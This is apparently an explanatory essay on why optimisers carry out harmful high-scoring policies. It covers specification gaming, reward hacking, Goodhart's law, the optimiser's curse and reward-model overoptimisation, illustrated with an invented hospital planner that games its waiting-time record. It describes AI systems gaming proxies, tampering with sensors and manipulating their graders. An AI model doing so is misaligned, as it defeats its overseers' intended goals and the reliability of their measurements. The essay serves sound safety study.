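# Why an AI would carry out a harmful policy it has found: the objective function and the selection step

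## The question and the terms it needs

An optimiser is a computer program that searches through possible plans for one that scores well on some measure. Its builders choose the measure to stand for something they care about, such as short queues at a clinic. Sometimes the search finds a plan that scores very well but does harm, or one so far from what the builders had in mind that its score is meaningless. The question is why the program would carry out such a plan, since carrying it out is a separate step from finding it and need not follow.

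Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dangerous behaviour does not imply malevolent intent, because a poorly specified objective can also produce it. They treat the common film explanation, that the machine has turned against its makers, as a distraction. Depending on its objective and environment, a system may select an action just because it improves the system's prospects of completing a task. This claim about mechanism is conditional, so it raises the question of which systems would make such a selection and at what step.

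The question matters in practice today. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) on tasks where unintended actions can earn a high score. Every model they tested took such actions at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings.

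### Policies, objectives and selection rules

A policy is a plan or rule of behaviour that a system could follow or propose. It can be a specific plan, such as "open the clinic on Tuesday evenings", or a rule that covers many situations, such as "offer each free slot to whoever has waited longest". An objective function, sometimes called a utility function, assigns a number to each policy, with higher numbers counting as better. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, a reward function gives numerical rewards as the program acts, and a policy's score is the expected total reward from following it.

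Designers always have two objectives, whether or not they notice. The specified objective (S) is the score they build, train or tell the system to raise. The intended objective (V) is what they wanted that score to represent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot-arm task in which the two differed. The task's designers wanted the arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is fairly difficult, the arm collected the reward by flipping the block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

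Another common name for the problem is "reward hacking". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "proxy reward" for S and "true reward" for V. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

The program receives only S. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states that nobody has direct access to the true reward function, so the system learns from a proxy that designers either write by hand or infer from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. V exists mostly in the designers' heads, and parts of it may never have occurred to them.

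The selection rule turns the scored candidates into the one policy that the system outputs or carries out. The standard rule, which the same paper writes as a formula, takes the policy with the highest proxy value, and a system that uses it is a maximiser. A designer could write a different rule, such as one that accepts any policy above a set score. A system "chooses" a harmful policy if its selection rule picks that policy from the candidates. The word need not imply deliberation or ill will.

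### What makes a policy pernicious

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *AI: requirements for pernicious policies*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, responded to the view that an AI which only answers or advises is safer than one which acts. He thought that sorting AIs into solvers, advisors and actors was the wrong distinction. He proposed asking of any design how likely its algorithm is to implement a pernicious policy, meaning one that scores high in the objective function but is "not at all what is ...".

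The definition does not require harm, although the adjective suggests it. Armstrong allows that such a policy could be harmless and entertaining, or much more severe. The day before, he had posted a list of mostly harmless ones, *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015). One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Another, learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target, received a reward for moving towards it and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in tiny circles near its starting point. A reader added the case of a school timetabling program that had to minimise students' trips between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user had forgotten to enter the distances from the cafeteria. The program treated them as zero and produced a timetable with no transfers, because on paper every student went from one building to the other through the cafeteria.

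These belong in the same category as far worse cases because both have a high S and a V that is low or irrelevant. Sharing that structure does not determine how low V is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises this point against the formal work on reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The existence of such a pair does not establish whether the policy the system ends up with is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic.

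*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold by comparison with ordinary behaviour. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a base policy. For a program that controls a car, the base policy might be typical human driving. Armstrong's definition sets no threshold, so "high" and "not at all" remain matters of judgement. The definition is loose for a theorem but good enough for asking about selection, because a selection rule that uses only S gives the same result whether V is slightly bad or disastrous.

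### Armstrong's four questions

A pernicious policy has to get past several conditions before a system implements it. Armstrong turns them into four questions about the algorithm:

1. Do pernicious policies exist, and are there many?
2. Can the AI find them?
3. Can the AI test them?
4. Would the AI choose to implement them?

His answer to the first question is that such policies trivially exist. Even a pocket calculator could in theory display a series of messages that manipulated its users into handing over the world, and then finish its sums. Skalse and colleagues later proved a related result. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Across all stochastic policies, which may pick their actions partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it ranks nothing above anything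 else. The theorem guarantees that S can rise while V falls, but not that V falls far, so it does not establish that there is a policy that is "not at all" what anyone intended.

Armstrong is more interested in how many pernicious policies are available to a system. An AI in complete control of a nuclear arsenal has many within easy reach, while one that can only give advice has far fewer, and most of those depend on persuading people to do something. On this view, physical precautions work largely by reducing the number of pernicious policies available.

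Whether the AI can find harmful policies depends mainly on how powerful its search is. A basic calculator follows a simple, tightly constrained procedure and will never find a dangerous policy. A program with the same objective function may well find one if it has vast computing resources and can search policies without restriction.

Armstrong calls the third question the big one, but the word "test" in it is easy to misread. One reader of the post took it to mean a safety trial and replied that humans should run the tests, at least in the early stages. According to a comment under the post, testing a policy means only establishing that it ranks high in the objective function. An algorithm has to be able to do that somehow, or there would be no point in having an objective function. A policy that is pernicious in the relevant respect does score high, so it passes the test despite the harm,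 unless S happens to register that harm.

Armstrong sees several ways in which a system could do the testing:

- If the objective function encodes a great many facts about the real world, the program has a virtual version of that world and can try its policies there. How much this matters depends on how closely the virtual world tracks the real one. Armstrong thinks objective functions that detailed are unlikely.
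- A much simpler objective will do if the system interacts repeatedly with the world. His example is a translation program that receives rewards for accuracy. Depending on what it knows and who hands out the rewards, it could end up manipulating its controllers, because once people supply the reward, all the complexity of human beings can show up in it.
- Human developers could do the testing without meaning to, by trying many designs and keeping those whose results they like best.

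He treats only the second route as a live problem for reinforcement learning. To address it, he suggests resetting the system periodically and tying the reward to criteria that are harder to influence.

### The calculator, and the question it never reaches

Armstrong returns to the calculator at the end of the post, and it is the only design he calls almost certainly safe. It only solves problems, its objective function is very simple, its algorithm has no holes, and it can neither find nor test a pernicious policy. He insists that its safety comes from the combination of these properties. Anyone making the same claim about another system has to examine its design, because being "just a solver" or having a simple objective is not enough. He also warns that a system that is "not certainly safe" is still far from "likely dangerous".

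A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists calculators as existing examples of narrow superintelligent oracles, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A calculator is safe despite this skill because it doesn't search over policies, so it never comes close to finding one that its makers would regret.

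For the same reason, we can learn little about choice from the calculator example. A calculator fails the second and third questions, and the fourth never arises. We can't learn what a system does with a harmful, high-scoring policy from a machine that cannot produce one.

Armstrong says least about the fourth question. He gives it one paragraph, and uses part of that to redirect the question, arguing that good design should make pernicious policies score low in the first place. He then remarks that for some designs, the existence of pernicious policies and the choice to implement them "could become quite distinct" matters. He mentions satisficers, which settle for a policy that scores well enough, and agents that use crude measures, but he does not work out how either would behave. He also sets aside, for the moment, badly programmed algorithms that might contain objectives of their own.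 Both omissions were reasonable in a short post, but they leave open how a plan that a program has only found and scored becomes the plan it acts on.

### A planner in an invented hospital

An example with invented figures helps to isolate the selection step. Suppose a hospital sets up a planning program whose only task is to cut the average waiting time in the hospital's records. The program has five candidate policies.

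| Policy | Minutes saved as recorded (S) | Value as intended (V) | Share of ordinary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the schedule alone | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Reorder appointments | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| Open an evening clinic | 20 | 18 | 15% |
| Sort cases by telephone before patients travel (telephone triage) | 25 | 22 | 14% |
| Start the clock only when staff call the patient in | 55 | −10 | 1% |

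S is the number of minutes by which the recorded average falls. V is the policy's value in minutes, as the managers understand the task. Each minute of real waiting saved adds one, and any harm to patients is subtracted. The program has S but not V, which the table includes for the reader. The last column gives the base distribution, which is how often each policy would come up if the hospital asked its managers for ideas, without a program searching for high scores. Mostly they would suggest changing nothing or rearranging appointments. About one suggestion in a hundred would be to move the start of the clock, because people also game their targets.

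The evening clinic and the telephone triage score a little higher than they are worth, as happens with any rough measure, but nobody would call them pernicious. The fifth policy takes 55 minutes off the recorded wait by leaving out the time people spend in the waiting room, though they sit there as long as before. Its value is below zero because managers who no longer see long waits in their figures stop doing anything about them, which leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had not changed the schedule.

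The answer to each of Armstrong's first three questions is yes in this hospital. The pernicious policy exists, and the program has found it and established that it would score 55. The program's selection rule determines which of the five policies it carries out, but the table does not include a selection rule.

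## The objective as written and the objective as meant

In the invented hospital, S and V nearly match on four of the five policies. They differ on the one that moves the start of the clock, and that difference is enough to cause the trouble.

### Two functions on one set of policies

S and V are functions over the same set of policies, and Sienicki and Sienicki use this set-up to work out which differences between the two functions matter. A difference in the numbers does not matter if both functions rank the policies identically. If S were always twice V plus ten, for example, the figures would hardly ever match, but the ranking, and so the top policy, would be the same. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking.

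A difference in ranking can also be harmless if it affects only policies that the system would never select. A maximiser selects only from the policies with the highest specified score, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether every one of those policies is acceptable by human and safety criteria. If one is not, the objective may have a defect. They do not predict that the system will carry out that policy, since tie-breaking, permissions or another safeguard could still prevent it.

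Good agreement between S and V on average gives little protection against choosing a harmful policy. Of the hospital's five policies, the harmful one scores highest, even though the correlation between S and V is about 0.78 when we weight the policies by how often managers would propose them. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so anyone checking the recorded wait against ordinary practice would conclude that it was a decent measure.

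Sienicki and Sienicki also give a condition under which the gap is tolerable. Suppose S and V share a scale and never differ by more than ε on any policy. Then the policy with the highest S falls short of the best available V by at most 2ε, because S can be ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. Without the clock policy, the largest gap in the hospital is 3 minutes, so a maximiser could lose at most 6 minutes. It actually loses nothing, because telephone triage ranks first on both S and V. With the clock policy, the largest gap is 65 minutes, so the bound is 130 minutes, which is too large to be useful. The actual loss is 32 minutes. The limit ε has to hold for every policy the program can reach, but designers can usually check only the policies they have tried, and the error may be much larger for policies that optimisation finds.

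### Three causes of the gap

Designers sometimes leave out a term, such as the penalty for moving away from the target in the case of the simulated bicycle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designers to people drafting a contract, who also have to translate a goal into terms that someone can implement. Economists have long studied why contracts are incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list unintended errors, problems of enforcement and the effort of thinking and drafting as reasons. They see the same pressures in AI, where some sources of value are hard to measure and engineering is expensive. A designer may therefore leave out a term knowingly because it is too difficult or expensive to include.

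In other cases the designers have the right goal in mind but can't measure it, so they measure something that usually accompanies it. The height of the red block's bottom face was a stand-in for stacking. Recommendation systems often rank items by engagement, which can be computed from clicks, although their operators may want users to spend their time well. For large language models, the score comes from human annotators, another AI's labels or a program that checks answers, all of which are stand-ins for what the developers want.

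The score may also come from a signal that the policy can affect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might close its cameras. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the model that scored it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. In such cases, S can track V very well until the policy interferes with the signal. The hospital's clock is another example, as is Armstrong's translation program, which manipulates the people who grade it.

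Researchers sometimes distinguish such "reward tampering" from gaming a reward function that stays intact. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects show up in the state of the environment. The two problems also have overlapping causes, since "mess seen" is a stand-in for mess. The distinction is still useful because the problems need different repairs. A designer can add a missing term to a reward function that is being gamed, but adding terms for dust and spills won't help if the robot detects both through cameras that it can close.

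### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied omission mathematically. In their model, a state of the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then increases the proxy until it reaches the highest attainable value, or without end if there is none.

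Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem guarantees that optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level, however low, if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for every utility level, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact. Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient for a guarantee covering every such proxy. Diminishing returns can ensure it. Under some further technical assumptions,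 it is enough that the benefit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7 (these figures are invented), and nothing can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. If the program raises revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two, utility climbs to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still rise, so the program continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1,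 less than at the start.

The loss in this version is modest because I set the floor at zero.

 The theorem's unlimited loss needs an omitted attribute that can go on falling, and a real attribute may or may not do that.

The result also depends on the proxy staying fixed and on the robot being free to reduce the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax both assumptions. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, increasing a suitably written proxy also increases utility, although they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly between revisions and never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the plan with the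 best worst-case outcome is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about scarce resources. They call a proxy and a true reward a hackable pair if the two ever rank two policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the kitchen is omitted. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the reverse. In this example, omitting rooms is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the least valuable room the proxy includes.

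That robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. The main theorem covers much larger sets, including the set of all stochastic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It allows two cases. Either one reward function is constant, which is the only case the paper's abstract mentions, or the two functions rank all policies identically. Neither case gives a designer a useful simplification, because a constant proxy leaves nothing to optimise and a proxy with an identical ranking already contains every preference the designer hoped to avoid writing down.

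The reason is easiest to see for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose that S and V never clash and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both, and the program can reach any level in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two. Any other policy matches one weighting on S and one on V. If those weightings differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which is a clash. The weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, so S and V give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that choose afresh in each state. Their result extends to any set of policies with "volume", and it still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy are considered.

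The hospital example shows both the strength and the weakness of the theorem. Without the clock policy, S and V rank the remaining four policies identically. But if the program can randomise, it could choose telephone triage with probability 61% and reordered appointments otherwise. This mixture saves 19.93 recorded minutes on average and is worth 18.1. The evening clinic saves 20 recorded minutes and is worth 18, so it ranks above the mixture under S and below it under V. The pair is therefore hackable, although choosing the clinic over the mixture loses only a tenth of a minute in V.

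*Correlated Proxies* calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" for this kind of reason, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value. These rarely matter, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. Skalse and colleagues add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately faulty proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

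The result changes when the policies are restricted to a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies in these environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by also requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The broader conclusion still holds. But knowing that a safe proxy exists does not help a designer recognise one, and the proof starts from the true reward, which nobody has written down.

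Hackability has no scale, so judging how bad a pernicious policy is requires a separate measure of how far V falls. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. Any outcome below it is harmful, even if the robot only knocks over a vase. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which is typically far worse. The degree of catastrophe is how far the outcome has moved from baseline value towards orthogonal value. The clock policy is harmful because its value of −10 is below the baseline of 0, but the table gives no orthogonal value, so we can't tell whether the policy is catastrophic.

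### The size of the gap at high scores

Statistical work on Goodhart's law addresses the size of the discrepancy more directly. The law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply it to the selection of trained models, and the same arithmetic works for policies. They define the discrepancy as the proxy minus the true goal, or S − V in the notation used here, and examine it among candidates with very high proxy scores.

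Whether optimising a proxy serves the true goal depends largely on the tails of two quantities, the goal itself and the discrepancy between proxy and goal. A quantity has a heavier tail if it takes extreme values more often. If the goal has the heavier tail, a very high proxy score usually reflects real value, and optimisation stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers falls to zero. It can even turn negative, in which case selecting harder on the proxy makes the expected outcome worse.

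The effect of optimisation on the goal depends on how the goal and the discrepancy are related, as well as on their tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which the goal has a light tail and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. Optimisation drives the goal towards zero in this case, as comparing the tails would suggest, but the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail.

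Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This argument is weaker than the theorems, which cover only particular families of distributions. As Maier and colleagues stress, nobody can measure the relevant tails without a formal statement of the true goal. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that a proxy is safe at very high scores, but it also means nobody can show that a given system is in the strong case.

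### An objective that leaves nothing to choose

Armstrong's preferred remedy is an objective under which few or no pernicious policies exist. If there are none, the AI cannot choose one.

This is easy to arrange in the hospital. If the record starts when patients arrive, the clock policy saves no minutes and scores 0. Telephone triage then has the highest score, 25, so a maximiser selects it. The program uses the same selection rule as before and is no more considerate.

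The aim is also less demanding than the theorem about unhackable proxies might suggest, because S only has to keep bad policies away from the top, not agree with V about every pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Leike and colleagues that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal, so a suitable S exists in principle. Finding it is harder. The hospital's repair worked because somebody already knew about the clock trick, but a powerful search may reach policies that nobody has imagined. Maier and colleagues add that there may be no single function for S to match, because people disagree about what they value, and experiments show that even one person's preferences are often inconsistent.

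A planner with a correct objective can still choose a bad policy if its predictions are wrong. Planners usually estimate a policy's score with a world model, an internal representation of how the world responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a faulty world model can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward function is right, and that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The planner may then select a policy with a high estimated score and a low real one. This policy is not pernicious in Armstrong's sense, because it does not score high on the true S, but it would affect people in much the same way. With trained systems, we are also assuming that training produces something that pursues S at all.

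The exceptions Armstrong named, satisficers and agents that use crude measures, might not choose a pernicious policy. A satisficer with a threshold of 15 recorded minutes would accept the evening clinic, telephone triage or the clock policy, and the scores alone do not determine which it carries out. If the hospital used a crude measure, recording only whether the average wait had fallen by at least 15 minutes, the clock policy would tie with the two honest ones.

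## What choosing amounts to in a program that maximises a score

The hospital's planning program still needs a rule for choosing one of its five candidates. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell sketched a program that picks the one with the highest score. He sent the sketch to the programmer Jaan Tallinn as part of a correspondence about how dangerous a very capable AI would be if it only gave advice (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky called his design the "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because it would work out the best course of action and display it, as Google Maps displays a route.

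### Karnofsky's program, line by line

In plain words, the program runs as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take the next action from the list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from the stored data.
4. Compute the utility of the predicted outcome.
5. If this number is higher than the leading number so far, make this action the new leader and store its number.
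6. Once the list runs out, report the leader.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for every action. Step 1 produces S. Karnofsky described it as a "human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants", so he assumed S would come about as close to V as a good human listener could get. The user's wishes enter the calculation only in step 1. The data and the list of actions are fixed, and Karnofsky thought only the prediction in step 3 needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

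The choice happens in step 5. In the hospital example, the highest score so far rises from 0 to 12, 20, 25 and finally 55, the clock policy's score, as the program works down the table. The program would still choose the clock policy if it came first in the list, because no other policy scores higher. The order matters only when policies tie, because a new action replaces the current leader only if it scores strictly higher. Under the crude measure that gives the evening clinic, telephone triage and the clock policy the same score, the program would keep whichever it checked first. In the table's order that is the evening clinic, so patients would avoid the clock policy only because of where it appears in the list.

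No step after the comparison checks whether anyone wanted the highest-scoring action. Step 6 reports the predicted consequences, so a person can check, but the program would select the same action if step 6 executed it instead of reporting it.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn picked the prediction function. He had argued earlier that an AI might do damage while working out an answer, for example by taking over resources for the computation. That danger is separate from the one in the hospital example, where prediction works perfectly. The comparison in the hospital's version of the program is also correct, since 55 is more than 25, but the 55 measures the wrong thing.

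### Actions the search never reaches

Step 2 assumes that the program can go through every possible action. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, quotes the program and objects that real planners cannot do this. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. To build something like it, he would start with A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial routes first, judging each by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If that were too slow, he would try weighted A*, which relies more heavily on the estimate to finish sooner. Its route may not be the shortest, but its length is within a known factor of the shortest.

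A program that can score any option exactly may still be unable to find the best one. A computer can count the moves in any Rubik's Cube solution it examines, but Yudkowsky points out that there was still no way to compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner for open-ended problems would be much further from the optimum, and its answer would depend on both the utility function and what the algorithm "finds easy to invent".

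A program cannot choose the clock policy if it never generates it, however well the policy would score. But moving the start of a clock means changing one setting, while telephone triage takes trained staff, so a search that began with changes that are easy to make would find the clock policy early. A program may therefore easily find this policy even though managers rarely suggest it.

Settling for a nearly optimal answer doesn't offer much protection either. Suppose a planner for the hospital is guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible score. Telephone triage scores 25 out of a possible 55, or 45%, so only the clock policy, out of the five, meets the guarantee. When a harmful policy scores far above the honest ones, even a planner that only roughly maximises the score has to choose it to meet such a guarantee.

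### More proposals, same rule

The effect of search strength is easiest to see in a method called best-of-n. The program draws n proposals at random from an ordinary source, scores each one and keeps the top scorer. When developers use it with a language model, the model writes n answers to the same question and a separate scorer picks the one the user sees.

The last column of the hospital table gives the ordinary source, which is how often managers would suggest each policy. No policy scores higher than the clock policy, so the program selects it whenever it appears at least once in the n proposals. Each proposal has a 99% chance of being a different policy, so the probability that none of the n is the clock policy is 0.99^n, and the program selects it with probability 1 − 0.99^n. The same method gives the probabilities for the other policies, and from these the average S and V of the selected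 policy.

| Proposals drawn (n) | Chance that the clock policy wins | Average S | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 8% | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 26.7 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 55.0 | −10.0 |

Patients benefit when the program compares a few proposals instead of taking the first. A single draw is often "leave the schedule alone", but eight draws usually include telephone triage or the evening clinic, and V almost doubles. Eight is the best number for this table. Beyond that, V falls because the growing chance of drawing the clock policy outweighs the shrinking chance of missing triage. From 51 proposals onwards, the hospital would do better to take a single suggestion at random, and from 116 it would do better to change nothing. The managers would not see this decline in their records, because S keeps rising as the number of proposals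 grows.

The policies, their scores and the selection rule are the same in every row, and only the number of draws, n, changes. At n = 1 the program reproduces ordinary practice, in which the clock trick is rare, and at n = 100 the trick is the most likely result. If managers suggested it only once in a million times, the program would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of selecting it. Rarity in ordinary behaviour therefore protects against a weak search, but that protection shrinks to very little as the search gets stronger.

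### The winner is usually overrated

The hospital's scores were exact, but most programs have to estimate theirs, and choosing the highest estimate creates a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than estimated, even when the estimate for each option is right on average.

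The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and the same calculation gives about 2.5 for a hundred. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest selects the one with the largest upward error.

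Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not need the options to be equal. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so the winner is overrated by at least as much as the truly best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overrating averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

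The overrating is greatest when the options are equally good. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the overrating drops to 0.54 and the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the overrating is 0.21 and the analyst is right 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler first published much smaller figures for the overrating, but they traced these to an error in their simulation and replaced them in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007). Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, an error in that estimate raises or lowers the value of all the plans together and gives none of them an advantage.

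So far the curse distorts the forecast more than the decision. If all the errors are of similar size and the analyst knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The decision gets worse when some options are harder to estimate than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains that an uncertain option can rank above a better one because its estimate can be further off. Suppose the hospital knows that telephone triage is worth 22 minutes and compares it with an untried scheme that is really worth 12. If the estimate for the untried scheme has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the scheme will rank first about 16% of the time.

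Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically and combine each one with what the analyst expected before the analysis, which pulls extreme estimates back towards more ordinary values. Ben-Haim cautions that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities.

This remedy would not help the hospital, because its 55 minutes contain no estimation error. The recorded average really would fall by that much. If the hospital adopted an overrated scheme, it might expect to save 30 minutes and find only 24 in its records. Under the clock policy, its records would show the full 55, and the problem would be discovered only when someone looked in the waiting room. Better data and predictions reduce the optimiser's curse, but they leave a systematic gap between S and V unchanged and increase the program's confidence in its choice.

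### Over-optimising a reward model

A learned scorer can have both problems at once. Developers of language models often use a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system pushes such a model's score higher. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. This let them select answers by proxy score and then check the gold score of each.

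The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 10 for 60,000. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

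Gao and colleagues also considered whether random error could explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting on the proxy then partly selects for noise, as in the optimiser's curse, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy score does. If gold score and noise vary equally, each extra proxy point brings half a point of gold on average, which is less than forecast, but the gold score never goes down. They concluded that either the noise breaks the assumptions of this calculation or something other than noise is involved. They expected the main cause to be systematic failure on unusual answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

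The calculation assumes a normally distributed gold score and noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that make a proxy fail at high scores. The experiment also uses a gold model that is correct by definition. Human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, so real systems have this source of error in addition to the gap that Gao and colleagues measured.

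Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers instead of picking among samples, led to a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

### Newer results on best-of-n

Researchers since then have mostly studied where the turning point lies and whether there has to be one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it the "hacking threshold", meaning the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. They present a theorem that under best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection increases. It can therefore rise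 throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout.

The theorem as stated claims too much, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score, 1 again between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward under best-of-n is then about 0.41 for one sample, 0.60 for five, 0.27 for thirty, 0.69 for three hundred and almost nothing for five thousand. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the higher peak, and one who took the recovery as a sign of safety and kept adding samples would see the average collapse. The hospital example has a single peak because V rises with S up to telephone triage and then drops once. As the number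 of samples grows, the average always approaches the true reward of the highest-scoring answers.

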